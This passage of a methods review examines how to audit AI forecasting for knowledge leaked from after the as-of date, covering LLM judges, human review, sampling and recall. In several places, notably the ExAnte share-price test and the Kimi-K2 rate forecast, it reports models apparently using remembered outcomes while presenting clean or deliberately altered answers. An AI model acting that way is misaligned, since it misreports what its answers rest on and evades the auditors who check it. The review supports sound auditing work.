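The weighted rate is a share of the influence, so it doesn't show how far the leaks moved the forecast. If all the claims together moved a forecast by only 0.01 and all of them leaked, the rate would still be 100%. An auditor should report how far the forecast moved alongside the rate.

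### Does the influence measure work?

Durant's contract gives a reason to doubt the influence scores. The model predicted a salary of $41.0 million a year, and the actual figure was $41.06 million. One of the five claims in its rationale revealed the contract, yet that claim received only 22% of the total influence, compared with the 20% it would have received if all five had equal shares.

This may be partly because another claim, that the maximum salary for a veteran player was about $39.9 million, nearly gives the answer by itself. But the model may also have remembered Durant's contract. Zhang and colleagues use the same model to score the subsets as to make the original forecast. The scoring prompt for salaries contains the question and a list of facts, and the one for court rulings names the case and both parties. Neither prompt includes an instruction to ignore what the model remembers.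 If the question is enough for the model to recall the contract, removing the claim about it will hardly change the prediction.

Remembering an outcome could substantially lower a model's weighted leakage rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model that doesn't remember the outcome starts at 0.50 with no claims. A leaked claim adds 0.40 and a legitimate one adds 0.08, so the rate is 0.40/0.48, or 83%. A model that remembers the outcome might start at 0.90, with each claim adding 0.04. Its rate is only 50%, although the rationale is the same and the model knows more that it should have ignored. Memory reduces the influence of both claims, but it reduces the leaked claim's influence more because that claim repeats what the model already knows.

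An auditor can check for this problem by looking at the forecasts the model makes without any claims. If those forecasts are much more accurate for events before the training cutoff than for comparable events after it, memory is probably distorting the weights. The auditor can also score the subsets with an older model that can't know the outcome, but that model may respond to the claims differently from the model under audit, so its weights would only be approximate.

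The prompt for stock rankings has a different weakness. It lists the companies and the evidence and asks for a ranking by expected return, but it doesn't state the period for the returns. The original task was to rank returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, so the influence is measured on a vaguer question than the one the model originally answered.

### How much leakage did the claim-level reviewer find?

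Zhang and colleagues report applying the reviewer to 337 cases: 100 US Supreme Court rulings, 137 basketball contracts and 100 rankings of five stocks each. Qwen3.5-35B made the forecasts twice, once with only an instruction to respect the as-of date and once with that instruction and a date-filtered web search.

| Task | Weighted leakage, instruction only | Most influential claim leaked | Weighted leakage, with search | Most influential claim leaked, with search |
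|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | 11.7% | 17.0% | 32.5% | 41.0% |
| Basketball salaries | 58.5% | 70.8% | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| Stock rankings | 26.0% | 28.0% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The same model's leak rate was only 5.2% on the older general forecasting questions described earlier, so the leak rate on one set of questions is weak evidence of the rate on another. Newspapers report basketball contracts widely, and a contract gives the exact answer to a salary question.

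The stock rankings cover the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, the model ranked five healthcare companies in the right order with only the instruction. Five of the nine claims in its rationale leaked, including one about Moderna's vaccine announcement of 31 January 2020, and the weighted rate was 55.7%. With search, all eight claims leaked and the rate was 100%.

Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the reviewer's labels, so nobody knows how many of these leaks a person would dismiss. The salary figure is particularly uncertain because of the strict reading of vague dates. In Durant's case, a claim dated only "June 2019" would count as a leak even if it came from a report published on 2 June.

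One test of the reviewer's labels comes from forecasts made without search, on questions whose outcomes were not in any model's training data. Leak rates there were below 1%, which suggests that the reviewer rarely flags leaks that aren't there. But a model without information about recent events will mostly cite old ones, which are easy to date. The test probably contained few claims close to the as-of date, where errors are most likely.

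### What does a judge check?

A judge that reaches the right verdict may have relied on something other than the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this with Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that include many of the internet's technical standards. Newer RFCs often replace older ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited an RFC that was no longer in force on a given date.

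Shah and colleagues used 48 replacements. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record wrongly showed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
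|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could often work out the right answer from the documents, but they caught far fewer errors when the record contradicted that answer. When warned that the record was incomplete, or told that it was an unverified note, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, though Claude's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma again caught at most 5 of the 13 errors it had stopped catching. False alarms also rose again wherever the judges resumed catching errors.

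A judge looking for leaks is in a similar position when a search engine or the forecasting model gives it a publication date. Zhang and colleagues tell their date checker to treat the supplied date as a candidate instead of a fact. This instruction resembles the warning in the RFC experiment, which helped some judges more than others. It would be safer to have the judge find the date on its own first, then compare it with the supplied one. The RFC task is different enough that the effect on leak audits could be smaller or larger.

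Shah and colleagues also include a control that leak auditors could copy. They repeat each faulty answer with an earlier date, when the cited document was still in force, and check that the judge accepts it. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. Without the control, this would have looked like excellent detection. In the Musk case, an auditor could move the as-of date to 1 November 2018, and a judge that compares dates should then stop flagging the settlement.

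A catch counts only if the judge names the right document and gives the right reason. By the same rule, a flag on the Musk rationale that quotes only the August tweet would not count, because the judge would have missed the leak that the trace does contain.

### Choices to make before the audit

Evaluators can change a leak rate considerably through choices that seem minor, so they should write these down before they see any results.

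An automated reviewer may assess a claim, a retrieved page, a trace or a whole question. Alur and colleagues make ten forecasts for each question. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of clean traces, and the errors are independent, about 10% of questions whose ten traces are all clean will have at least one false flag. Flag rates per question and per trace are therefore not comparable, even for the same reviewer.

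The evaluator must also decide whether to show the reviewer the outcome. A sensible order is to withhold it while the reviewer looks for late information, so that it doesn't influence what the reviewer flags. The evaluator can then reveal it, and the reviewer can mark which leaks gave away the answer and which revealed only other details.

Access to search matters most when the event is recent or the as-of date is close to the event. Without search, a reviewer depends on its training data, which may end before an event that the forecasting model has information about. Search results can also have wrong dates, so the audit should save the pages the reviewer relied on.

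The last choice is the threshold, or how much evidence is enough to flag a trace. With a judge like the one Alur and colleagues used, the evaluator could count every positive verdict or only high-confidence ones. In one robustness check, Alur and colleagues treated a question as compromised if it had at least five flags. With claim-level review, the evaluator could flag any trace that contains a leak, or only traces with a weighted rate of leaks above some level.

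A weighted threshold needs an exception for claims that state the outcome. If the limit were 25%, Durant's salary forecast would pass at 22%, even though its rationale stated the contract the model was supposed to predict.

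## How many flags do human reviewers dismiss, and how many leaks are never flagged?

When people check an automated reviewer's flags, the *dismissal rate* is the share of checked flags they judge not to be leaks. It was 80% in one published audit and zero in another.

Alur and colleagues checked 502 items by hand. Their judge had flagged 81 of these, and the human reviewers upheld 16 flags and dismissed 65. They also found 9 leaks among the 421 items that the judge had not flagged.

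Ma and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 search results that had passed their filter and used a language model, GPT 6.1 Sol, to check them for leaks. It flagged 137 results, and human reviewers upheld every flag. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the results the model had not flagged and found no leaks.

Both audits covered retrieved material, so neither shows how often people would dismiss flags on a model's own reasoning. Alur and colleagues call the items they checked traces, but these are a search provider's responses to a forecasting system's queries. The dismissal rate for reasoning could well be different, because reasoning contains guesses, plans and half-remembered facts, and a reviewer has no page to check it against.

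Li and colleagues audited reasoning and reported how often human annotators agreed with the automated reviewer, but not how many flags the annotators dismissed.

Even retrieved material doesn't always get a human check. BLF, one of the forecasting set-ups that Ma and colleagues compared with their method, relies on language models' verdicts alone. The paper on another, Agentic Time Machine, includes an audit sample but doesn't identify who labelled it.

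### Why the dismissal rate depends on how common leaks are

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that contain a leak. If the human reviewers judge every flag correctly, it equals one minus the dismissal rate. *Recall* is the share of leak-containing items that the automated reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of items without a leak that it flags.

Precision depends on recall and the false-alarm rate, but also on how many leaks there were to find. Take an automated reviewer that flags 90% of traces with a leak and 5% of clean traces, and give it 10,000 traces:

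| Traces with a leak | Leaks flagged | Clean traces flagged | Flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. When leaks are rare, clean traces outnumber them so heavily that a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. A dismissal rate of 80% therefore doesn't show that a judge is bad, and an evaluator who switched to a judge that flags less might miss real leaks.

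A judge can also be useless even when reviewers dismiss few of its flags. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested language models that check a customer-support agent's work. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted mistake each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. A small model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones.

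Those 397 flags carried no information about which runs were faulty, because correct runs were flagged as readily as faulty ones. Recall was still 99%, and a reviewer would dismiss only 25% of the flags, because three quarters of the runs were faulty. If only 5% of the runs had been faulty, reviewers would have dismissed 95% of the flags.

The same thing happens with a judge that is merely weak. A larger model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 184 of the faulty runs and 33 of the correct ones, a dismissal rate of 15% on the test set. Mohammadi calculates that its precision would fall to 9% if 5% of runs were faulty, so people would dismiss 91% of its flags.

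Mohammadi recommends comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from, and subtracting the judge's flag rate on the correct runs from its rate on the faulty ones. The difference was about zero for the small model, and 0.83 for the larger model when it was given every step and told to check each one. An auditor can do the same with leaks by inserting a late fact into a clean trace and running the judge on both versions.

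The inserted leaks should vary in wording. One planted mistake was an invented promise, written in one of four versions, at the end of the agent's reply. The step-checking judge caught one version all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. Testing only the version it always caught would have made the judge seem to catch every invented promise.

The auditor also needs plenty of clean traces. The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs are faulty, precision could be between 55% and 100%, so reviewers might dismiss anywhere from none to nearly half of the flags.

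### When the judge and the human reviewer apply different definitions

A reviewer may dismiss a flag because the judge misread the text, or because the reviewer was looking for something else, in which case the judge may have been right.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, encountered this when they tested how well language models catch errors in answers written from source passages. They altered the passages to contain a false claim. In one set, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. Models wrote answers from the altered passages, and judges compared those answers with the original passages.

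The judges were told to flag any factual error, but an automatic label recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted claim. If a judge flagged an answer that didn't repeat the claim, the flag counted as a false positive.

A human reviewer read 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the judge had found a real error other than the planted claim. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim but wrongly credited the US Securities and Exchange Commission with a change to lease accounting that the source attributed to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. In 2 other cases the automatic label was wrong, and 1 case was unclear.

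So the human reviewer dismissed none of the 25 flags as a genuine false alarm, although the automatic labels would have dismissed them all. Selvam and Ghosh use the *rule of three* to show how much uncertainty such a small sample leaves. If none of *n* independent checks finds a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 12% for 25 checks. They chose the cases to find out why the apparent false positives arose, so the sample can't give a false-alarm rate for the whole study.

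A leak audit can go wrong in the same way when the judge and the human reviewer define a leak differently. Suppose a judge is told to flag any information from after the as-of date, and it flags a mention of Biden's withdrawal in a forecast as of January 2023. A reviewer who counts only knowledge of the winner as a leak will dismiss the flag, even though the judge followed its instructions.

This may explain some of the 65 dismissals in the audit by Alur and colleagues, whose judge prompt mixes a broad definition of foreknowledge with a narrow one. They don't break the dismissals down by reason, so the 80% may reflect both the judge's mistakes and disagreements about what counts as foreknowledge.

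Ma and colleagues used a single criterion that counts only realized facts. It excludes schedules and speculation, which are probably a common source of disputed flags. This exclusion and a newer model may both help explain why their reviewers dismissed no flags.

The reviewers may also have known the model's verdicts. Ma and colleagues organised the human check by verdict, and they don't state whether the reviewers could see it. The reviewers' agreement with the model on all 1,137 items makes this worth asking, because language models make mistakes with dates. In a forecast about the 2026 Hugo Awards, the model that filtered the study's search results judged a page from September 2025 to be later than the April 2026 cutoff and removed it.

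### How many leaks did the judges miss?

Dismissals are easy to count because reviewers have read the flags. Missed leaks are scattered among thousands of items that nobody has read, so the evaluator has to estimate their number from a sample.

The judge used by Alur and colleagues flagged 236 of 4,411 search responses, or 5.35%. They estimated the number of leaks as follows:

1. Reviewers upheld 16 of the 81 flags they checked, or 20%. Applied to all 236 flags, this gives about 47 real leaks.
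2. The checked items contained 25 leaks, of which the judge had flagged 16. This gives a recall of 64%.
3. If 47 leaks are 64% of the total, there are about 73 leaks, and the judge missed about 26.
4. 73 out of 4,411 is 1.65%.

The recall estimate from the second step is probably too high because flagged items make up 81 of the 502 items in the checked sample (16%) but only 5.35% of all responses. A simple random sample of the same size would have contained about 27 flagged items.

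Checking extra flagged items provides enough of them to measure precision, but it also overrepresents caught leaks in the sample. In an extreme case, an evaluator who checked every flagged item and only ten unflagged ones would probably find no missed leaks and report a recall of 100%.

The remedy is to estimate flagged and unflagged items separately. Reviewers found leaks in 9 of the 421 unflagged items they checked, or 2.1%. Applied to all 4,175 unflagged responses, this gives about 89 missed leaks:

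| | Published estimate | Flagged and unflagged estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks flagged | 47 | 47 |
| Leaks missed | 26 | 89 |
| Recall | 64% | 34% |
| Responses with a leak | 1.65% | 3.1% |

The right-hand column is recalculated from the counts in the November 2025 report by Alur and colleagues, who did not publish this result themselves. It relies on the 421 checked items being typical of all unflagged responses. If the 502 items came from a different set of searches, neither column is reliable.

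The 2.1% estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only nine leaks. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%, or roughly 40 to 170 missed leaks. Even at the lower end, 2.0% of responses would contain a leak, more than the published 1.65%.

Alur and colleagues describe their judge as a high-recall detector and consider it relatively safe to trust that unflagged items contain no leaks. They report that it missed leaks in 1.8% of items, or 9 of the 502 checked. But the sample contained 25 leaks, so the judge missed 36% of them.

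An unflagged response is about 98% likely to be clean, mostly because leaks are rare. On the recalculated figures, 3.1% of all responses contain a leak, compared with 2.1% of unflagged ones. If an evaluator removed every flagged response, about two thirds of the leaks would remain.

The judge in the audit by Ma and colleagues did much better. A check of 1,000 unflagged results found no leaks, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 9,863 unflagged results, or about 30, could still contain one. At that upper limit, the leak rate would be 1.7% instead of 1.37%, and the judge's recall would be 82%. Ma and colleagues warn that their check doesn't establish the judge's recall or show that its miss rate is zero.

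The share of forecasts affected by leaks may be larger than 1.37%, because each forecast draws on several results. For GLM-5, one of the models Ma and colleagues tested, the filter kept an average of 7.6 results per forecast. If leaks occurred independently, about 10% of its forecasts would have had at least one. Leaks seem likely to cluster in a few questions, which would lower that share.

### Does a dismissal rate carry over to another model?

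Alur and colleagues rejected gpt-oss-120b's score because 17.09% of its news queries leaked, but they appear to have counted the judge's flags without correcting for false ones. If the 80% dismissal rate from the 502 checked items also held for these queries, the leak rate would be 3.4%.

That would be a mistake if leaks were more common in this run, because the dismissal rate falls as leaks become more common. It is safer to assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, though even they can change with the material. The flag rate is then

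flag rate = recall × leak rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − leak rate).

On the figures above, the judge flagged about 4.4% of clean responses. A flag rate of 17.09% then implies that about 21% of the queries leaked if recall is 64%, as published, or just over 40% if it is 34%, as recalculated. Either way, human reviewers would dismiss only 15% to 20% of the flags.

For the 3.4% estimate to be right, the judge would have had to flag about 14% of clean responses, three times the earlier rate. This is possible, because the run used a different benchmark, but a higher leak rate is a simpler explanation and fits the model's suspiciously good score. The estimates still range from 3.4% to over 40%. To narrow the range, someone would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from this run.

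The share of the benchmark affected, 57%, is harder to interpret, because a question with more queries is more likely to get a false flag. At a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, a question with five clean queries has a 20% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

### How well did people agree with an audit of reasoning?

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check models' written reasoning for logical consistency and for references to anything knowable only after the as-of date. When the prompt asked for reasoning and included the as-of date, GPT-4o found no such references in 98.8% of traces from models trained specifically to reason and 98.2% of traces from the other models.

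Human annotators then judged 36 of the traces independently. They agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them for both late information and logic. Li and colleagues also report a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.86 for late information and 0.64 for logic.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If two reviewers each pass 95% of traces at random, they will agree about 90% of the time without having read anything. Kappa is

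κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Li and colleagues don't give the underlying counts, but the rounded figures nearly determine them. Agreement of 94% means 34 of the 36 traces. A kappa of 0.86 fits if both sides found late information in 9 traces, both found none in 25, and they disagreed on 2. If each side flagged one of those 2, each found late information in 10 of the 36 traces. Chance agreement is then

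(10/36)² + (26/36)² = 0.60,

and kappa is (0.944 − 0.599) / (1 − 0.599) = 0.86.

For logic, the figures fit if both sides found a fault in only 2 traces and again disagreed on 2. Almost every trace passed, so the agreement expected by chance is 85%, and the same 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.64.

The reconstruction also gives a rough dismissal rate. GPT-4o must have flagged between 9 and 11 traces for late information, and the annotators dismissed at most 2 of those flags, or 18%. (The figures would also fit the reverse pattern, with late information in most of the traces, but that is unlikely when so few traces in the full audit had any.)

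This rate doesn't apply to the full audit. More than a quarter of the 36 traces contained late information, whereas GPT-4o flagged under 2% of the traces in the full audit. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean traces there, more than half of its flags would be false. A sample of 36 is far too small to detect a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The agreement figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the agreement rate (34 out of 36) is 81% to 99%, and an approximate interval for the kappa of 0.86 is 0.67 to 1. One more disagreement would have lowered the kappa to about 0.79.

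Li and colleagues conclude that their audit reliably detects explicit violations, and therefore that the advantage models kept on events they could remember must come from knowledge not stated in the traces. They may well be right, but the validation is weak evidence for it. The annotators read about 26 traces that GPT-4o had passed. Even if they had found nothing, by the rule of three, up to 12% of all the traces it passed could contain late information. The annotators and GPT-4o could also have missed the same leaks, which would raise kappa.

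A larger check would have been practical. Nine models answered about 200 questions three times each, producing roughly 5,400 traces for this prompt. If GPT-4o audited all of them, it flagged about 90, few enough for one person to read in full. The reviewer could then have spent the remaining time on traces that GPT-4o passed.

### How to run the human review

The evaluator should write a definition of a leak before anyone reads a trace, and give the same definition to the judge and the human reviewers. The definition should cover the cases people are most likely to disagree about, such as scheduled events and facts that a model mentions only to exclude them. Selvam and Ghosh found most of their apparent false positives in answers that refused the question or pointed out conflicting evidence. Traces that mention a late fact and then exclude it may likewise produce apparent false positives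 in a leak audit.

Reviewers should also record why they dismiss a flag. The judge may have dated the information too late, flagged a prediction, or misquoted the trace. If most dismissals involve predictions, the evaluator can rewrite the judge's instructions, and if most involve dates, the judge may need better search results. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", because a forced choice hides the cases that the definition doesn't settle.

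#### Blinding and second opinions

Reviewers who know that the judge flagged a trace tend to look for a leak until they find one, and may skim a trace that the judge passed. The evaluator can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged traces in random order and hiding the judge's verdicts. Hiding whether the forecast was correct also helps, since a reviewer may be more suspicious of a correct forecast.

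Reviewers who can't see the judge's quote may miss the relevant sentence, because a reasoning trace can run to thousands of words. One solution is to have reviewers record a verdict without the quote, then show them the quote and let them revise. The evaluator should keep both verdicts, because the revisions show how many leaks people miss when they read unaided.

Two people should independently read each trace in at least part of the sample, and a third can settle disagreements. Selvam and Ghosh list their reliance on a single reviewer as a limitation, and note that a narrower reading of the task would have changed how they classified some flags. Evaluators who report a kappa should also publish how many traces both reviewers marked as leaks, how many both passed, and how many each marked alone. The same four counts for the judge and the final human verdict give the dismissal rate.

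#### Sampling the unflagged traces

The smaller the miss rate an evaluator needs to rule out, the more unflagged traces reviewers have to read. If they find no leaks in 300 traces, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 traces and find no leaks.

The evaluator should draw flagged and unflagged traces at random from their own groups, and record the size of each group. The estimated number of traces with a leak is then

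F × (u / f) + N × (m / n),

where F is the number of flagged traces, of which reviewers checked f and upheld u, and N is the number of unflagged traces, of which they checked n and found leaks in m. Recall is the first term divided by the total. The evaluator can check any proportion of flagged traces without distorting the result, because each group counts according to its real size.

Reviewers learn more from the same amount of reading if the evaluator divides the unflagged traces by risk. Forecasts about famous events from before the training cutoff are more likely to contain leaks from the model's memory than forecasts about obscure ones, so reviewers can read more of the traces about famous events. The formula then needs a separate term for each risk group.

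Running the same judge several times is a poor substitute for this reading. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three runs of the step-checking judge, and the vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. All three runs missed 32 of those 42.

Precision and recall also apply only to the set-up the evaluator tested. Mohammadi repeated one test two months later with the same model and instructions, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge reached a different verdict on 111 of the 400 runs. An evaluator who changes the judge's model, prompt or software should have people check a new sample before relying on the old rates.

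## Can a trace look clean when the model has used forbidden knowledge?

Experiments show that models often use facts from after the as-of date without mentioning them in the trace. Reviewers can find only what the model wrote down, so even a careful review can miss this.

### How well do models obey an as-of date?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave models an earlier cutoff date in the prompt and tested whether their answers changed to match it. They wrote three sets of questions:

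- 675 questions ask directly about a fact that has changed, such as who the US president is, with a cutoff in 2022.
- 303 ask for the meaning of a word that has changed, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, when it meant the sound of a clock.
- 689 ask about something that a later event altered. With a cutoff in 2018, for example, the model has to give the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The expected answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021.

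On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the first set, 70.0% of the second and 19.2% of the third. The instruction worked fairly well when the question asked for the forbidden fact itself, and poorly when that fact was only a cause of the answer. Forecasting questions mostly resemble the third set. A question about who will win the 2024 election doesn't mention Biden's withdrawal, but the withdrawal affects the answer.

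Even when a model succeeded, it may not have ignored what it knew. In the first and third sets, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction changed its choice. A model could choose 2020 for the Olympics by remembering the postponement and picking the date people expected before it. This works because there is an old answer to pick. A forecaster has to judge how likely an event seemed at the time, and a model that knows the outcome can't recall that in the same way.

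Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve obedience on the same three sets. They had the model write one sentence restating its cutoff and another recalling relevant facts with their years, and only then answer. They also tried the usual request to think step by step. The table shows how often models chose the right answer on questions from the third set:

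| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall sentences helped every model, but each still failed on about three in ten questions or more. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads a model to retrieve later facts related to the question. This complicates auditing, because an auditor may have to ask for reasoning to get a trace to read.

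Step-by-step reasoning did help on another test, which used 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. Llama 3.3 had to say whether an event of that name had ever occurred, given a cutoff zero to nine years before the event. It answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the instruction alone, 82.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.5% with both recall sentences. But the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that just made the model say "No" more often would also have raised its score. A fairer test would include cutoffs after the event, when the right answer is "Yes".

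Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the third question set in the study by Gao and colleagues and on 56.7% in the later study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly when given no cutoff, which may account for part of the difference.

### Worse answers are not proof of obedience

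Sometimes the instruction has no visible effect. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its actual training cutoff in October 2023. After that cutoff it was right only 40% of the time, though this figure comes from very few quarters. A forecaster who knew nothing after 2010 could not have scored 98% on the quarters that followed.

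Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a lower score wouldn't have proved obedience either, because the model might have been pretending to be a worse forecaster. This seems to have happened in one test from *ExAnte*, a benchmark of questions asked as of a past date. Models had to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. The test included only prices that the model could recall when given no cutoff, and counted a prediction as a leak if it came within 3% of the actual price.

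When the prompt only named the date, 86.6% of GPT-4o's predictions were leaks by this measure. Explicitly telling it to use no later information cut that to 7.2%. But the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, which is more than most of the shares cost at the time. A few absurd answers could have caused much of that increase, but GPT-4o clearly wasn't making better forecasts. If it recalled the price and deliberately gave another, it still used forbidden knowledge to choose its answer, and an auditor looking for suspiciously accurate predictions would have missed that.

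Models also differ greatly in how well they follow this kind of instruction. With a cutoff one year before an unexpected event, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the event's exact date 71.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On share prices, however, Claude followed the instruction least well of the three, with 43.9% of its predictions within 3% of the actual price.

### Later information in remembered figures

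A model may also try to follow the instruction but fail because it mixes up earlier and later information. Economic statistics are useful for detecting this because the US government publishes a first estimate of a quarter's growth within weeks and then revises it for years. A forecaster working when the first estimate came out would have had only that figure.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimate of growth in each quarter. The weighted average that best matched Claude's answers for 1980 to 2019 put 66% of the weight on the first estimate and 34% on the fully revised figure. If the first estimate was 2.0% and the government later revised it to 3.0%, Claude would typically recall about 2.3%.

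Claude was allowed to use everything it knew here, so it misremembered the figure rather than disobeying an instruction. But a model told to forecast as of that quarter would probably start from the same blended figure. An auditor who read "growth was about 2.3%" in the trace would see a slightly wrong number for the right quarter and couldn't tell from the sentence that the error came from a later revision.

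Crane and colleagues then told Claude not to use data from any later quarter, and tested whether the next quarter's growth still affected its answers. They defined

error = first published estimate for this quarter − Claude's figure,

surprise = next quarter's actual growth − what professional forecasters expected it to be.

Nobody could have known the surprise in advance, so it should be unrelated to Claude's error. But Claude tended to remember a quarter as stronger if the next one turned out unexpectedly well. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, Claude's figure was about 0.16 points higher for each extra percentage point of surprise. From 1960 to 1989, it was 0.27 points higher.

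This evidence is weaker than the evidence about revisions. The effect appears only after adjusting for current growth, recent growth and forecasters' expectations, and it disappears when the analysis covers all of 1960 to 2024. The interpretation also depends on the professional forecasters having used the available information well. Crane and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

They also tested whether Claude could identify which statistics were already public on a given day. For each day in the 60 weeks from January 2014, they asked ten times about each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator cited a figure that the government had not yet published. Each indicator had this problem on fewer than 7% of days, but different indicators seldom had it on the same day. In January 2015, for example, Claude's answers seem to have followed the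 usual schedule, which would have put the December employment report on the 2nd, but the government published it on the 9th. A forecast as of 5 January could therefore cite December's unemployment rate by mistake, and an automated reviewer that assumed the usual schedule would pass it.

### A clean explanation of a perfect forecast

A trace may give an auditor little evidence that a model used forbidden knowledge, as an interest-rate forecast in *Fake Date Tests* shows. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI, to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. They told it to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except three statistics in the prompt, which put the rate at 3.0% in May 2005, with growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%.

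Kimi-K2's explanation began with a statement that the model had used only information available through 15 May 2002. It then cited the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s to support a forecast that the Fed would raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of the next eight scheduled meetings, to 5.0%, which is exactly what the Fed did.

A reviewer who checked the date of every claim in the explanation would find nothing to flag, because the precedents are from 1994 and 1999 and the Fed normally schedules eight meetings a year. A good economist might have made the same forecast from the same figures. But the model may have remembered one of the best-known series of rate rises in recent history and found reasons for it afterwards, and the explanation would look the same either way.

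We can't tell from one forecast which happened. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore compared many forecasts made under real dates with forecasts made from the same statistics under a date in 2030. None of the three models they tested gave consistent forecasts under both. This result raises serious doubt about the real-date forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the models remembered the outcomes because, as Eliseev and Seleznev warn, a model might react to the date itself.

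### Scores on events that models have and have not seen

Li and colleagues looked for hidden leaks in nine models' scores on yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions resolved between 2023 and 2025. About 200 "seen" questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have learned the outcomes. About 275 "unseen" questions had resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have known the outcomes.

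Each model answered under four conditions. Li and colleagues either told it to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 or gave no such instruction, and asked it either to answer directly or to reason first. They then calculated

gap = average Brier score on unseen questions − average Brier score on seen questions.

Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive gap means a model did better on the questions it had seen. If the instruction worked and both sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero.

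When models answered directly, the instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap averaged 0.086 for the three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. The average across all nine was about 0.07, which implies a gap of roughly 0.14 without the instruction. The remaining gap is about twenty times the difference between the forecasting system and the superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison.

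The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage fixes outcomes such as election results more firmly in a model's memory. An evaluator who tested the instruction only on business questions could badly underestimate leaks in political forecasts.

When there was no as-of date, asking models to reason made them do worse on seen questions and better on unseen ones. Li and colleagues think that models answering directly go straight to a remembered outcome, and that having to reason interrupts this. Once the instruction was in place, reasoning made little difference. The gap grew slightly, to 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

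Yet the written reasoning looked almost perfect. GPT-4o's audit, described earlier, found late information in fewer than 2% of the traces.

The traces that contained late information, about 1.6% of the total, were too few to explain most of the gap. If each of those forecasts would have scored 0.24, the models' average on unseen questions, and the leak improved it to a perfect zero, the average score would improve by about 0.004 (0.016 × 0.24), or a twentieth of the gap. GPT-4o may have missed some leaks, and the human check was too small to rule out late information in up to 12% of the traces GPT-4o passed. Even leaks in 12% of those traces would add only about 0.03 to the improvement, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained. If the gap is due to leaks, most of their effect came from knowledge that the traces didn't state.

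### Is the gap really due to leaks?

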